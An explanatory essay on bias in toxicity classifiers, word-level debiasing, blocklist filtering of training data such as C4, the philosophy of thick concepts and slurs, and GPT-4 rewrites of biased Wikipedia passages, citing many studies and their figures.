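| Gender swap | 0.879 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.657 |
| Both | 0.873 | 0.027 | 0.006 | 0.667 |

Swapping removed most of the difference in errors between men and women, with a small loss of accuracy on tweets, while the debiased embeddings did little by themselves. But errors did not become much rarer. The classifier was still poor at telling abusive templates from harmless ones, and its ROC-AUC on them reached only 0.667. The test was also a little unfair, since many of the templates are rude without being sexist.

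Better data helped more than either treatment. Park and colleagues trained the same network on a larger and more carefully collected set of 60,000 tweets, labelled for abuse in general. With no treatment, the differences were 0.037 and 0.017, and ROC-AUC on the templates was 0.997.

### Swear words and dialect

Hiding a few words from a classifier does not hide a dialect. African American English, a variety of English common among Black Americans, differs from other varieties in grammar, spelling and the meanings of ordinary words. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues reported that features of this dialect were correlated with toxicity labels in hate speech datasets, and that raters judged tweets in the dialect less toxic when the researchers pointed out the dialect. The raters' labels were therefore part of the problem, and a classifier that matches biased labels perfectly will also be biased.

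In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of making a classifier rely less on such cues. They trained RoBERTa on 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of them labelled toxic. None of their methods deleted words from the tweets.

One method trains the full classifier together with a simple model that can only count the listed words. The simple model accounts for what those words can predict, leaving the full classifier to learn from the rest of the tweet. The researchers then discard the simple model. Another approach keeps only a third of the training tweets. AFLite drops tweets that simple classifiers label correctly, on the theory that they contain obvious cues, and DataMaps can select the tweets that were hardest for RoBERTa to learn.

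The last two columns show the share of harmless tweets that each classifier wrongly flagged.

| Method | Accuracy | Tweets naming a minority group | Tweets with swear words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 10.2% | 64.7% |
| Discount swear words | 89.7% | 14.0% | 43.7% |
| Discount all listed words | 90.4% | 11.2% | 44.6% |
| AFLite | 93.9% | 11.3% | 68.0% |
| DataMaps, hardest third | 94.5% | 6.3% | 62.0% |

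Discounting swear words cut false alarms on tweets with swearing by about a third, but it lowered accuracy and raised false alarms on tweets that named minority groups. Training on the hardest tweets reduced false alarms on tweets that named groups but made little difference for tweets with swearing. For slurs and other possibly offensive names for groups, the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 14 harmless tweets. If so, the untreated classifier wrongly flagged 12 of them and the best treated one flagged 10, too small a difference to mean much.

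The results for dialect were no better. The untreated classifier flagged 16.8% of harmless tweets in African American English. Discounting the dialect lowered this to 16.1%, and training on the hardest tweets lowered it to 13.7%.

Zhou and colleagues then tried correcting the labels. They used GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, to translate tweets from African American English into the English more typical of white Americans. If a tweet had a toxic label but a classifier rated its translation harmless, they changed the label. "Retweet if you fuck with this!!!!" became "Retweet if you like this!" and lost its toxic label. They changed 954 of 8,260 toxic labels this way. They checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed with 84% of them on average.

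Relabelling reduced false alarms on the dialect to 12.7%, the best result of any method. It also did best on 12,000 tweets from people who had stated their race:

| Method | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 |
| DataMaps, hardest third | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 |
| Relabelling | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 |

Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so the comparison assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often. The second row is still informative because training on the hardest tweets, which had reduced false alarms on the dialect, barely narrowed the gap between Black and white authors.

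Relabelling still left about two thirds of that gap, and Zhou and colleagues tested it only on dialect. They also warn against using GPT-3 this way in practice, because it was probably trained on little African American English and can produce toxic text itself. They recommend translations written by people, and raters who speak the dialect.

### Why hidden information survives

A classifier can often recover a hidden word from the words that usually accompany it. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed how much of this information survives in word embeddings that other researchers had treated to remove gender bias. One treatment starts by finding a "gender direction", roughly the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she". It then removes that component from every word that should be neutral:

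w′ = w − (w · g)g

In this formula, w is a word's embedding, g is the gender direction scaled to length 1, and w · g measures how far the word leans towards "he" or "she". After the treatment, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he". But it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because the treatment shifted all these words in much the same way.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had originally leaned most strongly male and the 500 that had leaned most strongly female, and had a program sort their embeddings into two clusters without gender labels. For embeddings debiased after training, the clusters matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words. For embeddings from another method, which confines gender to one removable number during training, the figure was 85.6%. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and used it to predict which way another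 4,000 had leaned. It was right 88.9% of the time for the embeddings debiased after training and 96.5% of the time for those from the other method.

These were the most strongly gendered words in the vocabulary, so the information was easier to recover than it would be for ordinary words. The experiments show that a classifier could use the information, but not whether it would. Still, a program that screens job applications could learn from such associations to prefer men, even if it never received the words "he" or "she". Panda and colleagues found that BERT made as many false alarms with the identity words hidden as with them visible, which suggests that something similar happens with whole sentences.

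Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025), three staff members at the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK financial regulator, repeated this kind of test more widely in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*. They applied the gender-direction treatment to six sets of embeddings and extended it to ethnicity, age, disability, region and socioeconomic background. Afterwards, a simple classifier could still tell whether a word had originally leaned male or female 92% of the time in GloVe, a widely used set. Its accuracy was above 77% for every combination of embeddings and characteristic, compared with about 50% for guessing.

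They also tested the embeddings with analogies such as "able is to finance as disabled is to ...", which GloVe completed with "welfare". After treatment, the number of biased answers across the six sets rose from 28 to 78 for disability and from 10 to 32 for ethnicity, but fell from 15 to 14 for gender. Some of the increase probably reflects damage to the embeddings rather than stronger prejudice. One treated set produced "unemployed" for ten of the 15 analogies about rich and poor. Another test, which measures average associations between groups of words, found few of the expected stereotypes, and the treatment removed most of those it did find. That test alone might have made the treatment look successful.

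### Abuse without a listed word

Hiding words is meant to prevent false alarms. It cannot help a classifier detect abuse that contains no suspicious words, and much of the older training data had few examples of such abuse. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) reports that 73.9% of the hateful tweets in the collection Zhou and colleagues used contained a swear word.

ElSherief and colleagues built the opposite kind of collection, using tweets from the accounts of American hate groups. They removed tweets containing any word from either of two lists of slurs and swear words, and tweets that an existing classifier flagged as offensive. Raters then labelled 4,909 of the remaining tweets as implicit hate, which disparages a group through coded or indirect language. One example is "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white".

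Google's Perspective caught 61% of the implicit hate, and only half of what it flagged was hateful. BERT, trained on these tweets, caught 66%, and 72% of what it flagged was hateful. ElSherief and colleagues examined 100 hateful tweets that an improved version of BERT had missed. A quarter depended on how the tweet portrayed a group, as in a headline about "three Muslims convicted". Others relied on an unstated link between clauses (19%), coded symbols (15%) or irony (15%).

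The same classifier also flagged too many harmless tweets containing "Jew" or "Black". Hiding those words might reduce false alarms, but it would make some implicit hate harder to catch. If the same tag replaces "white" and "Catholic", the sentence about the best places to live looks the same as a remark about towns where most people are Catholic.

To separate these errors, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote *HateCheck*, 29 sets of short test cases based partly on interviews with staff at organizations that deal with online hate. They tested Perspective in December 2020, along with two versions of BERT trained on different tweets. The table shows the share of cases each classifier labelled correctly.

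| Test | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly expressed hatred of a group | 89% | 91% | 99% |
| Implied contempt for a group | 71% | 61% | 85% |
| Neutral statement naming a group | 21% | 59% | 84% |
| Slur reclaimed by the group it targets | 40% | 33% | 28% |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | 27% | 33% | 16% |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 13% | 12% | 4% |
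| Harmless swearing | 99% | 100% | 98% |

Hiding the group's name might fix many of the errors on neutral statements. It would not help with "No Muslim deserves to die", where the classifier has to account for how "no" changes the meaning of the sentence. It also would not help when somebody quotes an insult to object to it.

The last row may help explain why Zhou and colleagues had so much trouble with swearing. The second BERT was trained on the same collection of tweets as their classifier, but Röttger and colleagues counted only "hateful" tweets as positive examples, while Zhou and colleagues also counted "abusive" ones. The comparison is rough because the models and test sentences also differ, but it suggests that many of the false alarms came from how the labels were defined, which a word list can't change.

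A classifier can treat groups equally and still work badly. SiftNinja, another commercial product that Röttger and colleagues tested, was about equally accurate for all seven groups and labelled every neutral statement about them correctly, but it missed 91% of the hate.

Commercial services still had trouble with implicit hate when Hartmann and colleagues tested them in 2024. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful examples in ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-written implicit hate, compared with 21% in a collection of more explicit comments. Part of the problem was the threshold, since Perspective's ROC-AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, meaning it usually ranked hateful texts above harmless ones even when it flagged neither. Google's general text moderation service instead flagged too much. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

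### Newer moderation models

Language models avoid many of these errors. Wang and Song tested four of them on HateCheck in September 2026, and all four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases) above 95%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash correctly classified 84% of the cases that quote hate to condemn it, compared with 16% for Perspective in 2020.

The remaining differences between groups seem to depend less on whether a model reacts to a name than on how it interprets the sentence. Wang and Song asked each model to explain its decisions. Hy4 Preview missed hate against women in 30 templates that it labelled correctly for at least some other groups. In 22 of these, its explanation described the sentence about women as personal dislike or denied that the sentence targeted a group, but cited protected status when the same sentence was about another group. This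 contrast is consistent, though a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision.

Giving the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic made no significant difference to the gap for women. It did make Hy4 Preview worse at catching hate against immigrants. The model missed 13 cases it had previously caught, on the grounds that the definition did not list immigrants. A list of protected characteristics in the instructions can evidently cause the same problem as a list of words to hide.

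In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) also found that definitions changed models' justifications more than their decisions. They tested four general language models and four moderation systems on uses of three slurs that members of the communities concerned had labelled as harmless or derogatory. Whether a system was built for moderation explained little about how well it handled reclaimed slurs. Wang and Song found that reclaimed slurs accounted for 8 of the 13 false alarms that one of their models, GLM-5.3-Flash, made on cases about Black people.

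HateCheck does not test dialect, so a model could score perfectly on it and still flag harmless African American English. Dwyer and colleagues cite a 2024 report in *Nature* that chatbots interpreted queries in that dialect more negatively than queries in standard American English. This finding is a reason not to assume that newer models have solved the problem, although it did not come from a test of moderation.

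### Where hiding words does help

Hiding group names guarantees that two comments get equal scores if they differ only in which listed name they use, and it has little effect on overall accuracy. ROC-AUC was between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method Garg and colleagues tried, including no treatment. Hiding names is most useful when the label should not depend on the group at all, as with a rule against rudeness, and when the list covers nearly every name people use.

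For hate speech, the tag would have to show that the sentence names a protected group. Replacing both "women" and "trans people" with "PROTECTED GROUP" would force Hy4 Preview to label matching sentences about the two groups the same way. Wang and Song did not try this, and the shared label could still be wrong. The replacement would also fail on stereotypes and slurs that apply to only one group, so an engineer would need to test those separately with the original words left in.

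## What is lost when a loaded word is replaced?

When an editor replaces a word in an article, most readers see only the new version, whereas an engineer who hides a word from a classifier can keep the original text and try something else later. Readers lose little if the old word only expressed an attitude, as "magnificent" did in a report of a boxer's knockout win. But many loaded words also describe something, and replacing them can remove the description along with the attitude.

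### Facts that go with the word

The examples that Pryzant and colleagues published include several edits of this kind.

| Original | Edited version | Source of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| the Lapa massacre | the Lapa incident | MODULAR, after a user selected the word |
| the assassination of Carlos Marighella | the killing of Carlos Marighella | MODULAR, after a user selected the word |
| His exploitation of leased labor | His use of leased labor | Wikipedia editor |
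| Jewish forces overcome Arab militants | Jewish forces overcome Arab forces | Wikipedia editor |
| Activists have filed a lawsuit | Critics of it have filed a lawsuit | MODULAR |

"Massacre" is a strong word, but it also has a factual meaning, the killing of many people or of people who cannot defend themselves. A historian can check whether that happened. If it did, "massacre" is accurate, and "incident" leaves out that anybody died. The edit also changes what looks like the name of a particular event, so readers may have trouble looking it up. MODULAR left "massacre" alone until somebody instructed it to change the word.

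"Killing" is a much better replacement for "assassination", because readers still learn that somebody caused a death. They no longer learn that the killing was deliberate, or that the motive was probably political. Whether that matters depends on the rest of the article. If the next sentence describes a planned ambush, readers have lost very little.

"Exploitation" is harder to judge because it can mean simply using something, such as a coal seam, or using people unfairly. In the sentence, the practice began in 1874 and lasted until the man's death in 1894. In those years, several states in the American South leased prisoners to private employers, who often worked them in brutal conditions. If the man was one of those employers, "use" leaves out the unfair treatment. The editor may still have been right to change the word if the article cited no evidence of the conditions. The best correction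 would probably have been to write "use" and then report how the workers lived.

Changing "militants" to "forces" seems fair, since the original used a respectable word for one side and a suspicious one for the other. It would lose information only if the Arab fighters were irregulars and the Jewish fighters were not. "Killing", "use" and "forces" are all accurate if the original words were, so those edits remove detail without introducing an error. Changing "activists" to "critics of it" could introduce one, because activists who file a lawsuit may be campaigning for something, and the new sentence describes them as opponents of whatever "it" refers to.

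A weaker word can mislead even when it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* uses the example of a man who asked four questions at a talk. "He asked three questions" is true, but it suggests that he asked only three. Likewise, if a writer calls a massacre an "incident", readers may infer that nothing so terrible happened.

Some loss of meaning seems to come with the task itself, since raters judged that the human editors' corrections changed the meaning slightly more than MODULAR's edits did. But the raters agreed less about meaning (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33) than about bias (0.51) or fluency (0.65).

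Automatic scores are even less helpful. Pryzant and colleagues compared the human ratings with two of them, exact matches with the editor's sentence and BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words two sentences share. These scores correlated with the ratings for meaning at only 0.20 and 0.16. A developer who tuned a program to improve them could easily make it worse at preserving facts without noticing.

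### Broken grammar and lost sense

The 50 failures that the team examined by hand, mentioned earlier, fall into four groups.

| Type of failure | Share of the 50 | Still a valid neutralization |
|---|---|---|
| The program changed nothing | 38% | 0% |
| The program made a different change from the editor's | 42% | 80% |
| The output was garbled | 12% | 0% |
| The test pair was faulty | 8% | 87% |

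The second row counts in the method's favour, since most of those edits were wrong only because one editor had chosen differently. In the faulty pairs, the editor had corrected something other than bias, such as the name of a battle. Together, the valid edits in both rows make up about 41% of the "failures".

Six of the 50 failures (12%) were garbled sentences. The programs failed to match the editor a little over half of the time, so perhaps one output in fifteen was garbled. In one headline, an attacker shouted something that "proves terrorism is still here". The editor changed this to "may prove", but the program wrote "may may terrorism is still here", apparently adding the right hedge but dropping the verb.

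Pryzant and colleagues report that such difficulties were most pronounced when the edit replaced a factive or assertive verb. "Proves", for example, connects the attacker's words to a claim about terrorism and commits the writer to that claim. A good replacement has to keep the connection, weaken the commitment and fit the grammar of the clause that follows. "Magnificent" is easier to handle because a program can simply delete it.

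Both programs tended to delete a word when they should have replaced it with a better one. When a user selected "scandal" in a headline about a politician searching for a new focus "amid Russia scandal", MODULAR deleted the word and left "amid Russia". Another sentence said that people had often "misapplied" a term to men who were merely clean-cut. When set to change "misapplied", MODULAR produced a sentence saying that the term "has often been shown to" them. The result is grammatical but makes no sense, and it no longer conveys that people were using the term wrongly.

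These programs date from 2019, and a current language model would be unlikely to write "may may". But better grammar won't fix every edit to a factive verb, because whether "proves" is biased depends on whether the claim is true. Pryzant and colleagues recommended adding fact-checking so that a program could keep correct presuppositions.

### Can a description be separated from an attitude?

An ideal replacement would describe exactly the same thing as the loaded word and express no attitude. Philosophers disagree about whether such replacements exist. Much of the debate is about thick concepts, such as cruelty, courage and selfishness, which combine an evaluation with a description. "Bad" is thin, because calling an action bad evaluates it but barely describes it. Calling an action selfish also evaluates it as bad in some way, but adds that the person put their own interests ahead of other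 people's. "Exploitation", when it means taking unfair advantage of someone, seems to work the same way.

According to one view, called Separability, the evaluation and the description are distinct parts of a thick concept. According to Inseparability, they are fused, and nobody can extract one from the other. Supporters of Inseparability often rely on an argument by the philosopher John McDowell. Applied to "lewd", it runs as follows:

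1. Suppose that "lewd" consists of disapproval plus a neutral description that fits all lewd things and nothing else. Then somebody who did not understand the disapproval could learn the description and use the word correctly.
2. Such a person could not use the word correctly. To tell whether a new case is lewd, they would have to understand what people who use the word find objectionable.
3. Therefore no such neutral description exists.

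The second step is the controversial one, but experience gives it some support. Cruelty takes many forms, and philosophers have struggled to say what those forms have in common without relying on the idea of cruelty.

Defenders of Separability reply that the description need not settle every case by itself. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggest that an act is courageous if it involves accepting harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm, and is good for that reason. The description and the evaluation are distinct in this definition, but applying it requires judging which goals are worth the risk. This explains why an outsider would misuse the word.

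This seems to succeed as a defence of Separability, but it is less helpful to an editor, because the evaluation still helps determine what the word covers. Without the evaluation, "courageous" means roughly "accepting a risk for the sake of a goal", which is equally true of somebody who jumps off a roof to impress their friends. The neutral phrase is broader than the word it replaces, so a thick word may have no neutral synonym even if its meaning divides into parts.

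Simon Blackburn argues that we need to separate a word's description from its evaluation in order to criticize people's attitudes. When men call adult women "cute", he says, they are reacting with admiration or desire to an infantile, unthreatening appearance. To object, we have to be able to identify that appearance without admiring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests in reply that a concept that fuses the two can still imply a general description. "Cute" could imply something about an unthreatening appearance, even if no description captures everything the word covers. If so, even supporters of Inseparability can accept that an editor could recover part of the description.

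Alternatively, the evaluation may come only from how people use the word, and not be part of its meaning. Somebody might complain that a carnival "just wasn't lewd" and hope for better next year, apparently without disapproving of lewdness. But calling an action cruel "and not bad in any way for it" sounds contradictory. People who reject the values behind "chaste" also tend to avoid the word even in questions and in denials such as "Isolde isn't chaste", which do not call anybody chaste. The evaluation therefore seems easier to remove from some words and sentences than from others.

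#### Slurs and their neutral counterparts

Timothy Williamson argues that "Boche", an old slur for a German, applies to exactly the same people as "German" and adds only the implication that Germans are cruel. If he is right, an editor who replaces "Boche" with "German" removes the insult and keeps all the facts. Falbo, in *Slurs, Neutral Counterparts, and What You Could Have Said*, notes that philosophers with otherwise very different theories assume that every slur has such a neutral counterpart.

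Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, go further and deny that slurs have any special insulting meaning. Their example is "mudblood", a slur in the Harry Potter books for wizards whose parents are not wizards. A speaker can say "I love mudbloods!" without contradiction, but the word is still offensive. Real slurs offend even when somebody only quotes the word or counts its letters, although quoting a word normally prevents its meaning from having any effect. Unrelated words that look or sound like a slur can also offend. If a slur's offensiveness is not part of its meaning, removing that offensiveness should lose no information.

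The question is far from settled. Hom (2025) argues in *Inflammatory Content* that a theory based on meaning can answer these objections. He also finds the objectors' alternative, which attributes a word's offensiveness to its sound and written form, underspecified and too ambitious.

Foster (2023), in *Busting The Ghost Of Neutral Counterparts*, rejects the assumption that an insulting word and its polite partner apply to the same things. Many people called the 2016 remake of *Ghostbusters* a "chick flick", but presumably nobody called it a romantic comedy. Foster collected social media posts in which people distinguish between the words in dozens of other pairs. One person writes that a politician "is a boomer at 37", and another tells somebody that they are a baby boomer but not a boomer. In Foster's view, the words in each pair are not equivalent, but they overlap because people associate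 them with many of the same stereotypes.

Williamson's supporters could answer that these speakers are using the insulting word loosely, to mean a person who fits the stereotype. That is plausible for some slurs, but less so for words with no obvious neutral counterpart. Falbo cites Robin Jeshion's example of "hillbilly", for which "Southerner" is much too broad. Even a polite substitute may not be neutral. Lauren Ashwell argues that calling a woman "promiscuous" assumes there is a proper number of sexual partners for her. One could reply that a counterpart only has to be less offensive than the slur, but an editor who wants a neutral article needs a neutral word.

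Foster's list also pairs "McMansion" with "(expensive) tract home", meaning one of many similar houses that a developer builds on a piece of land. In the Wikipedia sentence about small cottages making way for "these McMansions", the editor replaced the loaded word with "homes". That removed the contempt but also the contrast in size, which was much of the point of the sentence. "Large new houses" would have kept the contrast.

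This example suggests that the philosophical problem is more serious for a word list than for a person. McDowell's argument concerns a neutral description that would fit every case a word covers, but an editor has to describe only one case. "The guards beat the prisoners and withheld their food" reports cruelty without the word "cruel", and an editor can write it without a general definition of cruelty. The editor does need to know what the guards did, and the new sentence is longer. A program that only exchanges one word for another doesn't have those facts and can't add the extra words.

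### Whose words disappear

Replacing "exploitation" with "use" mainly disadvantages the workers, because readers no longer learn how they were treated. It is hard to measure how often this happens, but researchers have measured a more drastic form of lexical debiasing, in which language model developers discard whole web pages because they contain a listed word.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of English web pages that Google's researchers used to train the language model T5. To remove offensive content, C4's makers dropped every page that contained any word on a blocklist. The list, originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words, included "sex" as well as slurs and obscenities.

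The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), which contained 42 billion of the collection's 198 billion words and punctuation marks (21%). One listed word was enough to remove a page, so a long medical article could be discarded for a single mention of sex. Longer pages have more chances to include a listed word, which is presumably why the discarded pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed.

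Dodge and colleagues had a program sort 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual, while others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be discarded than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The team checked 50 such pages and reports that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Most of these pages were therefore the kind the filter was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

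The differences between dialects were larger. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. A program trained on tweets and census data assigned the dialects, so some labels are probably wrong, but these errors seem unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

The blocklist worsened C4's severe shortage of African American English, but it was not the main cause. Pages in African American English made up 0.07% of the final collection. Since the list removed 42% of them, they must have made up only about 0.11% before. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on such data to work poorly on text by and about minorities, although they did not test this. They recommend against using blocklists on web data at all.

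Later work found smaller losses, which affected different people. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran several filters on samples of web pages from 2024 and counted the mentions of named people that each removed. Their "post-colonial" groups are people from formerly colonized countries and from minorities such as African Americans. The first two filters are word lists and the other two are classifiers.

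| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |

C4's list removed women nearly twice as often as men, but across the whole collection this would lower women's share of the mentions only from about 21.5% to 21.2%. Some of the removals were intended, since the most common occupation among the Western women that it and similar filters removed was pornographic actor. Others look like mistakes, since the phrases that most often triggered the HateBase list included "married to" and "of white".

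Perspective treated the four groups almost equally, while profanity-check removed Western women about four times as often as Western men. So replacing a word list with a classifier may help, depending on the classifier. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only people with entries in a public database, most of whom are presumably well known, so their figures may not hold for everyone else.

Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues in which filtering toxic text out of the training data made language models worse at recognizing toxicity.

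*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still describes dictionaries of toxic keywords as a popular way to filter training data. It is unclear how many current models depend on them. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that the recent reports usually describe their filtering vaguely or not at all.

### When the weaker word is the right one

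Defenders of word-level tools can answer that a person should review every substitution in prose. A reviewer who sees both versions will reject "may may" at once. "The Lapa incident" is more dangerous because it reads smoothly, but a reviewer who sees that the original word was "massacre" can at least ask what happened at Lapa. MODULAR lets users overrule its choice of word, and UnBias-Plus shows the original phrase beside its suggestion. Most of the bad edits described here would do no harm if the reviewer took the time to check them. Human review does not work for training data, because nobody can read 30 million discarded pages.

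A reference work may also have good reasons to prefer the weaker word. Wikipedia's "Murder of" articles page advises editors not to put "assassination" in a title, even if a death appears to be one, unless the word is part of the event's established name, because it may be a contentious label. The articles on the killings of Abraham Lincoln and John F. Kennedy keep "Assassination" because that is what people commonly call those events. By the same reasoning, "the killing of Carlos Marighella" might be a sensible title, while "the Lapa massacre" should stay if that is the event's usual name. Under this rule, the choice doesn't depend on an individual editor's feelings about the word, but editors still have to research what other sources call the event.

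"Murder" raises a further problem because it means that somebody committed a crime. *When does Wikipedia say "murder"?* describes the edits to the article on Renée Good, whom an officer of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot dead in Minneapolis in 2026. The article was first titled "2026 Minneapolis ICE shooting". Within about 36 hours, 207 accounts had edited it and the title had become "Killing of Renée Good". "Killing" is stronger than "shooting", which doesn't show that anybody died, and it leaves the courts to decide whether the killing was murder.

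## Do language models that rewrite whole sentences do better?

A language model can use more words than a one-word swap allows. It can turn "these McMansions" into "large new houses", or change a sentence's structure, attribution and certainty at once. If an article says that a trial with 40 participants "revealed" that a supplement shortens colds, the model could write "In one trial with 40 participants, people who took the supplement had shorter colds". This describes the evidence more fully than any substitute for "revealed" could, so readers can decide how far to trust it.

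Software makers have started to suggest rewritten phrases as well as single words. Develop Diverse, which sells software for inclusive language, now offers up to three rewritten phrases where it used to list single words, but it still suggests a single word where one is enough.

The risk is that a model free to change anything in a sentence will also change parts that were not biased.

### What GPT-4 changed

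Ashkinaze and colleagues, whose models had done little better than chance at identifying biased passages, also tested whether GPT-4 could fix passages that an editor had found biased. They used 200 such passages from Pryzant and colleagues' corpus, including some in which the editor had changed several words. GPT-4 either rewrote each passage directly or first critiqued it and then revised it. They tested both methods with and without an extra instruction to change as few words as possible. All the instructions included Wikipedia's rules on neutral wording.

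The researchers compared the words GPT-4 removed with the words the editor removed, ignoring very common words such as "the". One passage began with "unfortunately" and said that people in Java seldom speak a certain language, "especially because they think out of date". The editor removed only "unfortunately". In one version, GPT-4 removed "unfortunately", "especially" and "think", and wrote that the language is rarely used, "possibly because it is perceived as out of date". Its recall is 100% because it removed the editor's one word. Its precision is 33% because only one of its three removals matched the editor's.

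| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite directly | 37% | 77% |
| Rewrite directly, few changes | 47% | 67% |
| Critique, then rewrite | 29% | 89% |
| Critique, then rewrite with few changes | 36% | 82% |

On average, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that editors removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editors had also removed. It changed about 14 words per passage, adding more than it removed (8.0 added and 5.8 removed), while the editors changed about 4 and mostly deleted (1.4 added and 2.4 removed).

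Precision is low partly because the model's edits are scored against an editor's correction, which is only one of several good ones. The Java sentence was ungrammatical, and GPT-4 fixed that too. But it also replaced "especially" with "possibly", which makes the reason for the language's decline less certain. The version that followed a critique dropped the residents' opinion of the language and mentioned only "changes in linguistic preferences".

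Recall has the opposite fault, because it counts the removal of a word as a success whatever replaces it. A caption described Mathew Brady as a "noted photographer", and the editor deleted "noted". After writing a critique, GPT-4 also deleted the word, but added that Brady was "widely recognized for his contributions to photography". Recall counts this edit as a success, although the new caption is more flattering than the old one.

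Another passage said that jurors "learned" at a trial how quickly coffee at 180 degrees can cause third-degree burns. GPT-4 changed this to "it was reported during the trial". Dropping the factive verb "learned" would be right if the claim were in dispute, but if coffee that hot does burn people that quickly, the edit casts doubt on a fact.

Two of the researchers checked 48 of the rewrites by hand for unnecessary additions and found them in 14. The most common were hedges and mentions of another side. In a passage about which operating systems supported a feature, GPT-4 added a warning that the level of support can vary and that readers should check the documentation. A word-swapping program could not have added this warning. The researchers found no invented facts.

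### Should readers or editors set the standard?

The researchers next asked 147 people in the United States to compare GPT-4's rewrites with the editors'. For each of ten passages, participants saw the original and two corrected versions, without knowing who had written which. GPT-4's versions all came from the instructions to make few changes.

Participants chose GPT-4's version as more neutral 70% of the time when it rewrote the passage directly, and 69% of the time when it wrote a critique first. They chose it as more fluent 65% and 57% of the time, respectively. In a smaller study that let people call the two versions equal, they did so 21% of the time and still chose GPT-4's version more often in the remaining cases.

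This is an advance on the programs of 2019. MODULAR reduced perceived bias somewhat less than the editors did, and GPT-4 reduced it more than they did. The two studies used different questions and passages, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

This result is limited because participants had no sources and no surrounding article. They could judge how a passage sounded, but could hardly judge whether it was still accurate. The researchers suspect that GPT-4's general polish helped it. The page also marked the changes in each version, and since GPT-4 had made more of them, participants may have thought its versions were more thorough.

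An editor is better placed to judge accuracy, but one editor's decision isn't a definitive standard either, since GPT-4 sometimes corrected wording that an editor had missed. Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that their participants resemble Wikipedia's readers more than its editors, and that the two groups may want different things. It seems sensible to let readers judge the tone and have people who know the sources judge whether the claims are still right. Editors would also have to check the rewrites, and checking 14 changed words takes longer than checking 4. The researchers worry that volunteers, especially new ones, may become discouraged if a program rewrites their sentences wholesale.

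### The herbal medicine clinic

One passage shows why good tone is not enough. It states that a clinic offers naturopathic medicine, acupuncture, nutrition counselling, Chinese herbal medicine and more, and "can treat many types of health conditions".

| Wording | Source | What the article now commits itself to |
|---|---|---|
| "can treat" | Original | The clinic is able to help with these conditions |
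| "treats" | Wikipedia editor | The clinic gives treatment for them, or its treatment works |
| "claims to treat" | GPT-4, after a critique | The clinic says it treats them, and there is reason for doubt |
| "provides services for" | GPT-4, directly | The clinic sees patients with them, and the article is silent on whether it helps |

Ashkinaze and colleagues read "treats" as more certain than "can treat", and think GPT-4 arguably followed the policy better than the editor did. But "treat" can also mean to give medical care, whether or not the care works. The editor may have thought "can treat" sounded like a boast about ability, while "treats" only described what the clinic does. On that reading, the editor's change reduced the slant.

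"Claims to treat" casts doubt on every treatment on the list. The doubt is fair if herbal medicine does little for a condition, but it is undeserved for conditions that nutrition counselling does help with, such as diabetes. Even "provides services for", which looks like the safest choice, is not always neutral. If good trials show that one of the treatments does not work, an article that lists it without mentioning the trials leaves readers with too good an impression of it.

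Every version therefore implies a position on the evidence, even if only that the article can leave it out. To choose well, an editor would have to find out which treatments the clinic uses for which conditions, and what researchers have found about them. The best correction might then be to add a second sentence. GPT-4 had only the passage and could not look any of this up.

### Rules, and permission to do nothing

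One way to limit this problem is to tell the model to leave a sentence alone when fixing it properly would require outside information. Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, built this instruction into a system that rewrites sentences according to Wikipedia's neutrality policy.

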